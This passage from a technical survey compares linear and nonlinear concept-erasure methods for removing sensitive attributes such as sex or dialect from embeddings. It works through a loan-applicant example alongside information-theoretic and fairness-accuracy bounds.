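The sign of the group feature identifies the group with a margin of 1. The score "twice the group feature plus the repayment feature" is 3 for everyone in A and −3 for everyone in B, giving a larger margin of 3/√5 ≈ 1.34, so the probe uses repayment as well. After INLP removes this direction, the vectors lie on a line, and the fifth column gives their positions on it (up to scale). The groups' averages are now 1 and −1, and a linear rule can still classify 700 people into the correct group. A second round removes the only remaining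 dimension, which also removes the information about repayment.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round generally mixes the two kinds of features in this way, and that enough further rounds can destroy the whole representation. In the extreme case where the probe relies only on task features, the first round damages those features and leaves the features for S untouched.

To test this on real text, they trained classifiers on data with only one value of S, so S could not help with the task and erasing it should have made no difference. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and S was the presence of negation words. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between S and Y except zero. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On a synthetic dataset, by the time accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended on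 S more than it had before the erasure.

LEACE addresses part of this criticism. It calculates its direction from the group averages, so records near a boundary can't distort that direction, and with two groups it only has to remove one dimension. In the last column of the table, both groups average zero, and the sign of the value still shows who repays.

It doesn't meet Kumar and colleagues' full standard, which is that erasure should leave task features alone. Whenever Y and S are correlated, the groups' averages also differ on the task features, and LEACE removes that difference too. If repayment were the only feature, LEACE would replace it with a constant. (He and colleagues' variant equalises the averages within each task class instead.)

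### SPLINCE and the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method SPLINCE, which they first called SPLICE, finds the linear map P that changes centred vectors least subject to

P Cov(Z, S) = 0 and P Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, Y).

This also has a closed-form solution unless the two covariances point in the same direction, in which case no single map can remove the first and keep the second.

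In the two-dimensional example, suppose Cov(Z, Y) points along (1, 1). SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). LEACE would map (1, 1) to (½, 1). Preserving the task covariance increases the average squared change from 1.5 with LEACE to 2 with SPLINCE.

But the choice between these erasers makes no difference if an ordinary linear model is refitted afterwards. Mean Projection gives (0, x₂), LEACE gives (x₂/2, x₂) and SPLINCE gives (x₂, x₂), and a linear model can compute any multiple of x₂ from each. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that linear erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions after refitting without regularisation. So SPLINCE can't recover task information that LEACE has deleted.

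The choice does matter if the refitted model has a penalty on large weights, as most do. The smallest sum of squared weights needed to output x₂ itself is 1 after Mean Projection, 0.8 after LEACE and 0.5 after SPLINCE, so the penalty for using the task direction is lowest after SPLINCE. The choice also matters if nobody refits the last layer, which is usual with language models.

Holstege and colleagues' experiments cover both cases. When they predicted from biographies whether someone was a professor, SPLINCE's accuracy advantage over LEACE and SAL grew as profession and sex became more correlated. In Llama 2 7B, they tried to erase stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. They measured the factor by which the odds of the model writing "he" rather than "she" changed with each one-unit increase in a stereotype score and in a factual score. A factor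 of 1 means the score had no influence.

| | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLINCE increased the influence of facts rather than preserving it. But in Llama 3 8B the influence fell from 19.02 to 13.43, and LEACE reduced it further, to 7.68. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and they report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

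Losing task information is still a problem. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation that separates S from task information before they apply an existing eraser. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage.

### Combining several linear predictors

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a system built from linear predictors can sometimes recover S even when no single linear predictor can. Under some conditions, S stays hidden from such a system when its decisions are yes/no, but this guarantee fails for decisions with more options.

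An existing result applies when no linear rule guesses S with an accuracy more than ε above chance. If the groups are also of equal size, it limits the parity gap of any linear yes/no decision to 2ε. LEACE doesn't guarantee a small ε. In the spread code, ε is 0.25, so the bound allows the full gap of 50 points.

With four classes, a linear classifier's predictions can reveal S completely. Suppose Z has two coordinates, with group A in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and group B in the other two, arranged so that no linear predictor of the group beats guessing. If a four-class classifier has weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), its highest-scoring class identifies the quadrant, and a second linear model can recover the group from that class. This is possible because picking the highest score is a nonlinear operation, even though each score is linear in Z.

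An eraser hid sex from linear probes in BERT embeddings of the biographies, but classifiers with four to eight classes still recovered it almost perfectly. These classifiers were trained to reveal sex, not to predict professions, so the result shows what a malicious recipient could do. In the yes/no experiments, ordinary profession classifiers leaked far less than classifiers built to leak.

### New data and nonlinear predictors

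LEACE calculates averages and covariances from a sample, and its guarantee holds exactly only on that sample. As He and colleagues point out, a fully trained logistic probe will score an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that sample by construction, so the score doesn't show how well the erasure works on new records.

Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, calculate how much of the group difference survives on new data. They assume N paired measurements, such as the same night's sleep recorded by two devices, with equal noise in every direction. If Z has d dimensions, θ is the length of the true difference and s² is the noise variance per dimension, then the expected share of the squared difference that remains is

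(d − 1) E[1/(d + 2J)] ≈ d/(d + κ), where κ = Nθ²/s²

and J is a Poisson variable with mean κ/2. LEACE, SAL and Mean Projection all leave this same share, because all three delete the difference they see in the sample, noise included.

With 64 dimensions and θ² = s², it takes 63 pairs to halve the difference and 190 to reduce it to a quarter. Reducing it to a tenth takes about nine times as many pairs as dimensions. A difference that is easy to detect can still be hard to remove. With d = 256 and κ = 128, a standard test detects the difference with probability 0.999, but erasing one direction leaves about two thirds of it. Extra records from the same people soon stop helping. In the sleep data, erasure based on 128 recordings from one participant left about 0.7 of the difference between devices in new participants, while adding participants kept reducing it.

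The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, so more data can't help against them. *MANCE* (2026) notes that LEACE equalises the groups' averages but not their covariances, which a nonlinear probe can exploit. In the loan table, the position after LEACE still determines the group, since −9 and 6 belong to B and −6 and 9 belong to A. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore use LEACE only as a first stage. Belrose and colleagues doubt that every nonlinear predictor can be blocked without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They suggest that, in the worst case, Z could contain S in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to remove something it could not feasibly decode.

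## The view that the attribute should be removed afterwards: nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure leaves almost all of the sensitive information available to a nonlinear predictor. Saillenfest and Lemberger used LEACE to erase sex from BERT embeddings of short biographies. A small neural network identified a person's sex with 99.4% accuracy before the erasure, and a new network did so with 98.6% accuracy afterwards.

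Researchers who favour nonlinear erasure aim for full independence between the erased vector and the attribute. Their eraser, usually a neural network, is itself an encoder. It takes the finished embedding X as input and outputs the erased vector Z, which later predictors receive.

### Why linear erasure in a kernel space is not enough

An obvious first attempt combines linear erasure with a kernel. Kernel SAL (kSAL), for instance, in effect converts each embedding into a long list of nonlinear features and then applies linear erasure to them, so that no linear predictor on the features can recover S. Akbari and colleagues object that an attacker can apply another nonlinear function to the remaining features.

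The spread code from the loan example shows the problem. The code is a single number x, which is 1 or −1 in group A and 0 in group B. Suppose the features are x and x². The average of x is zero in both groups, but x² averages 1 in group A and 0 in group B. Linear erasure therefore replaces x² with a constant and leaves x unchanged. An attacker can then recover everyone's group by squaring x again.

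A richer kernel supplies more features, but the attacker can still combine them in new ways. According to Akbari and colleagues, erasure in a kernel space would guarantee independence only if the features had an approximately Gaussian distribution. They instead apply the kernel after the eraser has produced Z, using it to represent what an attacker might compute from Z. No formula gives an eraser with HSIC(Z, S) = 0, so they have to search for one numerically.

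### FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD

FaRM (2022) and its kernel version KRaM (2023) train a neural network to spread out the embeddings of people with the same S, so that they no longer form a recognisable cluster. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that these networks compute invertible functions, which training makes nearly, but not fully, non-invertible. An invertible function can make S harder to recover, but it destroys no information.

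Their own method, LEOPARD, uses an orthogonal projection, which deletes whole dimensions. It looks for r dimensions in which the two groups have the same distribution. The projection has the form P = UUᵀ, where U is a matrix with r columns, and training minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²(PX for group A, PX for group B).

The first term keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups after projection, summed over Gaussian kernels of five widths. At the end, the program replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. The map is linear, but it can still stop nonlinear predictors from recovering the attribute, because they receive only the dimensions that remain.

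The MMD term did not remove strong linear signals well. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore first apply an orthogonal version of LEACE, then learn the projection on what is left. When they kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a probe identified sex with 55.9% accuracy after this two-stage erasure, compared with 82.1% after LEOPARD alone. The table gives their results on the biographies, using the two-stage version of LEOPARD.

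| Embeddings | Accuracy for sex (%) | Accuracy for profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Guessing the largest class | 53.5 | 33.5 |

LEOPARD did less well on tweets, where S was dialect and Y was sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both reduced accuracy in predicting dialect to 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%, and kept accuracy for sentiment at 73.9%. With only 15 of 300 dimensions left, LEOPARD's accuracy was 57.2% for dialect and 70.2% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the projection being linear. If an embedding encodes S nonlinearly across many dimensions, a projection has to delete most of them to remove S.

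The 54.1% probe result for LEOPARD with 50 dimensions also makes the erasure look more complete than it was. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a new profession classifier on the erased vectors and compared how often it predicted each of the 28 professions for women and for men. The absolute differences added up to 0.29. With more than two classes, half this sum replaces the parity gap in Aalmoes and colleagues' formula for an attacker's accuracy. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could therefore guess a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where chance is 50%.

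### Obliviator's alternating steps

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, removes S gradually. Each round has two steps:

1. A small neural network learns to compute Z by minimising HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, X′) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y). X is the original embedding and X′ is the input to the current round. The last term drops out if there are no task labels.
2. The program solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of Z that have zero covariance with S and as much covariance as possible with X, X′ and Y. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round.

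HSIC sums many separate patterns of dependence, so a network trained to reduce the total for S while keeping the total for Y tends to lose the weaker ones. The eigenvalue step compensates for this by making the surviving task information more prominent before the next network is trained. A single network without these rounds did not fully erase S, whether it had one hidden layer or four. Accuracy for sex and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated.

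Akbari and colleagues test erasure with ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels) and report the accuracy of the best one. Using both kinds was worthwhile because, after erasure with the single four-layer network, the neural probes did no better than guessing, while a support vector machine with a narrow kernel identified sex with about 80% accuracy. The neural probes did about as well once the eigenvalue step had reduced the number of dimensions, which shows that the information was already present in a form that was hard for them to learn.

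Obliviator reduced the accuracy of these probes to nearly that of guessing on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. In the main comparison, Akbari and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT for each task and gave Obliviator the task labels. The best rival method left the probes 14 percentage points above guessing on the biographies, 13 on the tweets labelled for sentiment, and 12 on those labelled for whether they mentioned another user. With an unmodified BERT and no task labels, the margins were 8, 9 and 12 points. Obliviator also preserved higher task accuracy than its rivals at every level of leakage.

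In another test, a network with five hidden layers did barely better than guessing even on its training records. This is better evidence that the groups overlap than a failure on new records, which might only mean that the network had overfitted.

The fairness results are less clear. On the tweets labelled for mentions, the average difference between the dialect groups' predictions fell from 0.219 to 0.006, as one would expect under near-independence. On the biographies with unmodified BERT embeddings, the average difference between the sexes fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. That is an average over 28 professions, so the differences still add up to about 0.41. By the same calculation as for LEOPARD, one could predict sex from the predicted professions alone with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Unless the 0.0147 comes from an early stage of erasure, it is hard to reconcile with a representation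 that contains almost no information about sex.

Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure. Training only makes an estimate of HSIC small.

### How much of the input can survive

Obliviator has to judge how much of the input it has preserved. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most that could survive under full independence. An eraser that computes Z from X without seeing S satisfies the identity behind Gupta and colleagues' estimate, I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S). Full independence makes the left-hand side zero, so

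I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | S) ≤ H(X | S).

An eraser that removes all information about S can therefore keep at most H(X | S) bits of the input, the uncertainty about the embedding that remains once S is known. Since H(X | S) = H(X) − I(X; S), the eraser must lose at least as many bits as the embedding contains about S. For two groups, this minimum loss is never more than 1 bit, a tiny part of what an embedding with hundreds of dimensions can hold. If some leakage is acceptable, every bit kept beyond H(X | S) adds at least one bit of information about S.

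The paper also constructs "perfect erasure functions" that reach this limit under two strong assumptions: the set of possible embeddings is finite, and no embedding occurs in more than one group, so X always identifies S. The eraser pairs each embedding from group A with one from group B that is equally common in its group, and gives both the same output. This works if the two groups have the same list of frequencies. If they don't, the method chooses outputs partly at random, which keeps Z independent of S, but Z retains fewer bits of information about the input.

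#### Two perfect erasers for the loan applicants

The loan applicants show why reaching the limit may not help with a task. After LEACE, they had these positions:

| Applicants | Number | Position | Absolute value | Three-value code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repay | 300 | −6 | 6 | "+" for 200, "?" for 100 |
| A, don't repay | 200 | 9 | 9 | "−" |
| B, repay | 200 | −9 | 9 | "+" |
| B, don't repay | 300 | 6 | 6 | "−" for 200, "?" for 100 |

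In each group, 60% of people have one position and 40% have the other. A perfect erasure function must pair −6 with 6 and 9 with −9, so it amounts to taking the absolute value. The result is exactly independent of the group and keeps H(X | S) = 0.971 bits of information about the position. But half of the people with a 6 repay, as do half of those with a 9, so the result is useless for predicting repayment.

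The three-value code, which assigns "?" at random, is also independent of the group, since each group has 200 people with "+", 100 with "?" and 200 with "−". It keeps the same 0.971 bits, because someone who knows the group and the code can work out the position. Yet a bank that uses it can be right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The limit applies to the total information about X, so it can't be used to tell an eraser that preserves the task from one that destroys it.

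The three-value code also shows that only a deterministic eraser needs matching frequencies to reach the limit. A random eraser can split common embeddings among several outputs and so reach the limit even when the groups' frequencies differ, which the paper states is impossible.

#### Tests on GPT-4 embeddings

On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the perfect erasure functions reached the theoretical limit. INLP and LEACE left information about the group, while FaRM and KRaM lost much of the input.

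The authors also erased religion from embeddings of online comments. They call these GPT-4 embeddings, but they came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. Their method left less information about religion than the other methods and preserved about as much of the input as the nonlinear ones. When they predicted the toxicity of comments from the erased embeddings, the scores depended less on religion and the prediction error rose only slightly.

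These embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, and the method has to estimate from a sample how common each embedding is, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply. Assuming a finite list of embeddings is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of words, which is the paper's own example. It is much less natural for comments, because a new comment's embedding usually won't be on the list, and the construction specifies outputs only for embeddings that are.

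### Reconstruction with the attribute supplied

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an eraser towards the same limit without having to list the possible embeddings. They use an autoencoder whose decoder receives S. The encoder e computes Z from X alone, the decoder d tries to reconstruct X from Z and the true value of S, and training minimises

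average ‖X − d(Z, S)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, S).

As in Gupta and colleagues' method, supplying S makes it unnecessary to encode S in Z. The method needs no task labels, adversary or alternating rounds.

Simai and colleagues argue that reconstruction is a better measure of preserved information than Obliviator's HSIC(Z, X). Multiplying every Z by 0.1 loses no information, but it can change HSIC, which depends on the kernel's width. Reconstruction has a direct connection to the information that survives. If Z is independent of S, then

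I(Z; X) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).

H(X | S) depends only on the data, so the eraser preserves more of X exactly when Z and S together determine X more fully.

#### The theorem and its main assumption

The theorem assumes that X = f(U, S), where U is everything in the embedding apart from S, and that different pairs (U, S) always give different embeddings. Its main assumption is that U is independent of S. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and Z is independent of S, then

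I(Z; X) = H(X | S) = H(U).

Perfect reconstruction makes H(X | Z, S) zero, which gives the first equality. The second holds because X and U determine each other once S is known, and U is independent of S. The eraser therefore reaches the 2025 limit, and no other deterministic eraser whose output is independent of S can preserve more. Simai and colleagues state this result for discrete variables. They emphasise that it assumes training meets both conditions, and that training may not.

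Imperfect reconstruction requires one more assumption, that for a given S, the change in U is at most L times the corresponding change in X. If the average squared reconstruction error is ε, then U can be recovered from Z and S with an average squared error of at most L²ε. This doesn't ensure that someone who has only Z can recover U.

The assumption that U is independent of S is hard to interpret when a task correlates with S. For the loan applicants, it holds only if U records whether someone did what was more common in their group. U then equals the absolute value in the table, which meets every condition of the theorem. By itself, this value contains no information about repayment, so the bank would also need to know the applicant's group.

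The decoder has the same problem. A user can convert an embedding by giving the decoder a different value of S, for example to make a woman's biography resemble a man's. Simai and colleagues call this steering, and prove that under ideal conditions it changes S and leaves U unchanged. Among the loan applicants, even this exact conversion would turn a member of group A who repays into a member of group B who doesn't.

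Simai and colleagues relaxed the assumption in a simulation. U had three independent normal coordinates, and S had four values that depended on the first coordinate with a strength α between 0 and 1. At every strength, a neural probe's accuracy for S stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z. The first became harder to recover as α increased, although most of it survived up to α = 0.5. At α = 1, S was the quarter of the population in which a person's first coordinate fell, so Z could keep at most the person's place within that quarter.

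This is reassuring about mild violations of the assumption, since erasure still worked and damaged only the coordinate that overlapped with S. But if a task needs that coordinate, the average over all of U understates the damage to that task.

#### Results on text

On the biographies, the autoencoder preserved more information about profession than Obliviator did, while sex could be predicted with about the same accuracy after either method. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without task labels.

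| Embeddings | Accuracy for sex (%) | Profession, Obliviator (%) | Profession, autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek | about 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| LLaMA | about 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

These differences are large, especially since the autoencoder was trained without the profession labels. They come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. On the tweets labelled for mentions, the autoencoder only matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels.

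The theorem doesn't explain why so much information about profession survived, because the absolute-value eraser would also satisfy it. The information probably survived because real embeddings place similar professions close together for both sexes, and a smooth network can preserve that arrangement more easily than scramble it.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether their erased vectors were independent of S. They computed HSIC on new tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the labels for S. If independence held, the test would reject it in about 1 of 20 samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never rejected independence. With 5,000, it did so in 13 of 20 samples of the tweets labelled for mentions and in 10 of 20 of those labelled for sentiment. For unerased BERT embeddings, it rejected independence every time. So the erasure removed most of the dependence,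 but the test could still detect some with a large enough sample.

The choice of probe mattered here too. On the tweets labelled for mentions, a neural probe identified dialect with 52.9% accuracy and a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 57.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Whether the cost comes from the model or the world

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure harmed task performance less with embeddings from more capable models. With DeepSeek embeddings and profession labels, fully erasing sex reduced accuracy for profession only mildly, whereas the loss with BERT was much larger. They suggest that the trade-off is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and not necessarily a fact about the world.

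The comparison supports at least part of this. The biographies and labels were the same for both models, so they can't explain the extra loss with BERT. Simai and colleagues' results suggest that the eraser also caused much of the loss. On the same BERT embeddings and at about the same leakage, their method raised accuracy for profession from 61% to 74%. The DeepSeek result also looks less favourable in their comparison, where Obliviator kept at most about 70% accuracy for profession, compared with 84.8% before erasure.

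Still, full independence implies demographic parity, which forces some errors whenever women and men hold professions at different rates, however good the model and eraser are.

The biographies allow a rough estimate of this limit. Before erasure, Saillenfest and Lemberger's classifier predicted professions at different rates for men and women, and the differences added up to 0.57. If the true rates differ by about as much, no classifier on a fully independent Z can exceed about 87% accuracy. That is above the 80% from unerased BERT embeddings and the 84.8% from DeepSeek, so unequal proportions alone don't make any of the losses seen so far unavoidable. Akbari and colleagues' suggestion is plausible on this dataset, and there may be considerable room for improvement.

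The limit does constrain accuracy when a task is easier to predict or the groups differ more. The original loan data determine repayment exactly, but any predictor that uses only a fully independent Z will misclassify at least 100 of the 1,000 applicants.

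## The view that full independence is the wrong target

The minimum of 100 misclassified loan applicants follows from a theorem that Zhao and Gordon proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). Critics of full independence conclude that Z should be allowed to reveal as much about S as the task label already does. Defenders reply that the theorem defines errors relative to recorded labels, which may reflect discrimination.

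### The bound on the two groups' errors

Let Err_A and Err_B be the shares of each group that a predictor misclassifies. If a yes/no prediction Ŷ satisfies demographic parity, then

Err_A + Err_B ≥ |P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Y = 1 | S = B)|.

The right-hand side is the base-rate gap. The proof has two steps.

1. If 60% of a group repay and the predictor approves 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group, because each error shifts the number of approvals by only one person. In general, |P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A)| ≤ Err_A, and the same holds for B.
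2. Parity gives both groups the same approval rate q. The distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from the first to q plus the distance from q to the second, and these are at most Err_A and Err_B.

For the loan applicants, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This bound holds whatever the sizes of the groups. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, a bank could have a 20% error rate in group B, make no errors in the other group, and still classify 99% of applicants correctly.

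Approximate parity requires less error than exact parity. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. US hiring guidelines use an approximate standard, the four-fifths rule, under which an employer may be liable if one group's hiring rate is below four fifths of the other's. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe this rule as parity with some leeway. If the groups' base rates differ by 20 points, a bank that applied the rule could approve 60% of group A and 48% of group B, and its error rates would have to add up to at least 8 points, compared with 20 under exact parity.

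### An independent code that reaches the bound

The three-value code from the previous section, which splits both groups 40/20/40, reaches the bound exactly. With its values renamed, it looks like this:

| Applicants | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repay | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| A, don't repay | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| B, repay | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| B, don't repay | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Everyone coded high repays and nobody coded low does. But everyone coded middle repays in A and defaults in B. (Someone who later learns whether a "middle" applicant repaid therefore also learns their group, a kind of leakage that a later section measures.)

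If a bank approves everyone in the middle category, it makes no errors in A and is wrong about 20% of B. Refusing them all reverses these error rates, and deciding by coin toss gives an error rate of about 10% in each group. So the regulator who built Z has fixed the sum of the two error rates, but the bank still decides how the errors are divided between the groups.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that independence brings the groups' error rates close together if outcomes are nearly free of noise and the best rule for predicting them from Z is nearly the same in both groups. In the example above there is no noise, but the best rules for A and B disagree about the 20% of people coded "middle". The theorem therefore allows the error rates to differ by up to 20 points, and they differ by that much if the bank treats all "middle" applicants alike.

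### The bound in bits

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a version that works for any number of groups and task classes:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S),

where H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the task label that remains once S is known. A short proof adds S to what Z is asked to predict, which can only increase the information:

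I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, S) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; Y | S) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S).

Under full independence, I(Z; S) is zero, so Z carries at most H(Y | S) bits about Y, and none if S determines Y.

For the loan applicants, the limit is 0.971 bits out of 1, which by itself would allow independence with almost no loss of information. The error bound is stricter. For a yes/no label, the uncertainty left after seeing Z, in bits, is at least twice the error rate of the best predictor. Errors on 10% of applicants therefore leave at least 0.2 bits of uncertainty, so no independent code can carry more than 0.8 bits, which is exactly what the three-value code carries.

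The information bound is most useful when S nearly determines Y, and Li and colleagues tested that case. They trained six bias-removal methods to predict blond hair on CelebA, using only photographs of blond women and non-blond men. The representations kept an estimated 0.55 to 0.57 nats of information about sex, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training, which kept essentially all of it. On similarly altered census data, none of the six methods removed a measurable amount of sensitive information.

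The methods therefore kept S rather than lose Y. Li and colleagues think this is because the training losses put more weight on accuracy. Besides the theorem, this test has another obstacle, which is that sex and blondness always coincide in the data, so a network can't learn which of them it should use. The more practical finding concerns weaker correlations. Earlier papers on coloured digits had tested only cases where the colours varied enough to be a fairly unreliable guide to the digit. When Li and colleagues made the colours more reliable, every method's advantage over ordinary training shrank and eventually vanished.

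### How the cost grows in practice

Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit to predict smiling on CelebA, with sex as S. They resampled the photographs to vary only the base-rate gap, keeping the overall share of smiling people, the share of each sex, the number of photographs and all the training settings the same. The last column below is the base-rate gap minus FairSplit's parity gap. FairSplit's two error rates must add up to at least this difference. All figures are in points.

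| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Average precision lost | Minimum sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 |

The loss of average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7, even though FairSplit only about halved the parity gap in most rows. Closing the gap entirely would presumably have lowered average precision further. The theorem concerns error rates and doesn't predict these losses, but the direction of the increase is consistent with it.

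Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows that the theorem doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. An ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5. Training against an adversary cut its parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the sum to 29.5. A tenfold heavier penalty only reduced the gap further to 2.8 but raised the sum to 36.0, an increase the bound didn't require.

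When a predictor makes mistakes anyway, it helps to know the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy that any predictor could achieve on the same data. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates this trade-off from labels that give the probability of a positive outcome instead of a yes or no.

It may be possible to reduce the parity gap somewhat without losing predictive performance. When Shkabrii and colleagues predicted attractiveness on CelebA, an adversarial method lowered the parity gap from 52.8 to 45.9 points with no loss of average precision. Both figures are above the base-rate gap of 40 points, and the bound constrains a classifier only when its parity gap is below the base-rate gap.

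### Conditional independence as the target

The usual alternative is conditional independence, Z ⊥ S | Y. The repayment code satisfies it, so a perfect predictor remains possible. Conditional independence also limits the parity gap. Any predictor that uses only such a Z has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f that are the same in both groups. It approves a share 0.6t + 0.4f of group A and 0.4t + 0.6f of group B, a difference of 0.2(t − f), or at most 20 percentage points. In general, the parity gap is the base-rate gap times |t − f|. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove that the parity gap can't exceed the base-rate gap and offer a way to train such a representation.

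Their method uses two adversaries. One tries to predict S from Z among people with Y = 0, and the other does so among people with Y = 1. Since everyone an adversary sees has the same label, it can't profit from the link between S and Y, and the encoder has no reason to hide that link. The encoder and the task predictor minimise

BER(Ŷ, Y) − λ [BER₀(Ŝ₀, S) + BER₁(Ŝ₁, S)],

while each adversary tries to reduce its own error. BER, the balanced error rate, is the false-positive rate plus the false-negative rate, and the subscripts indicate which label the adversary's examples have. An adversary that always names the larger group has a balanced error of 1, the same as guessing at random, so unequal group sizes don't help it. The balanced error isn't smooth enough to train on directly. Zhao and colleagues replace it with cross-entropy, weighted so that rare classes count as much as common ones,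 and train the adversaries by gradient reversal.

They use the balanced error for the task as well, because it helps equalise the groups' overall error rates. Under equalized odds, those rates differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between the false-positive and false-negative rates. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. If a bank wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would repay and never approves anyone who wouldn't, its error rate is 12% in group A and 8% in group B. If both kinds of error occur at a rate of 10%, the error rate is 10% in both groups.

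The experiments support the fairness claims better than the hope of avoiding a trade-off with accuracy. On Adult, with a heavy penalty, Zhao and colleagues' method reduced the gap between the groups' error rates almost to zero, while the gap stayed at about 12 points for every other method. But accuracy fell considerably, which they attribute to the balanced task loss, since only about a quarter of people in the data have high incomes. On COMPAS, where the outcomes are more evenly split, every method lost accuracy as the penalty increased, and theirs lost the least.

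Conditional independence avoids the bound that Zhao and Gordon proved, but it has other drawbacks. If repayment is harder to predict in one group, for example, equalized odds may require worse predictions for the other group. The condition is also defined for a single task label, so a representation that satisfies it for repayment may not satisfy it for another task.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

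All of this assumes that Y is accurate. Suppose instead that each group has 300 reliable borrowers, but the lender gave late payers in group A more time and recorded 100 of group B's reliable borrowers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are still 60% and 40%. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a similar example from Reuben Binns, in which lenders are more lenient with men.

A bank that approves exactly the 600 reliable borrowers satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes. Measured against the records, its error rate is zero in A and 20% in B, which meets Zhao and Gordon's bound exactly, but all of this measured error comes from mistakes in the records. A predictor that reproduces the records has no measured error and satisfies equalized odds, yet it rejects 100 people who would have repaid. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) defends parity on the grounds that it prevents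 a predictor from carrying over historical base rates, whereas a perfect copy of biased decisions can count as fair under a criterion that relies on the labels.

Biased labels are a serious problem for conditional independence too. Suppose Z encodes who is actually reliable. Among people recorded as defaulters, a third of those in B are reliable and none of those in A are. Z therefore depends on the group even after conditioning on the recorded label, so the training method above would penalise the encoder for keeping information that could be used to correct the records.

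In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) show that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate on the true labels. They assume that the groups' true base rates are equal, that only group B's data are biased, and that the amount of data is unlimited. In one model, a random share of B's positive labels become negative. In another, a random share of B's positive examples are missing.

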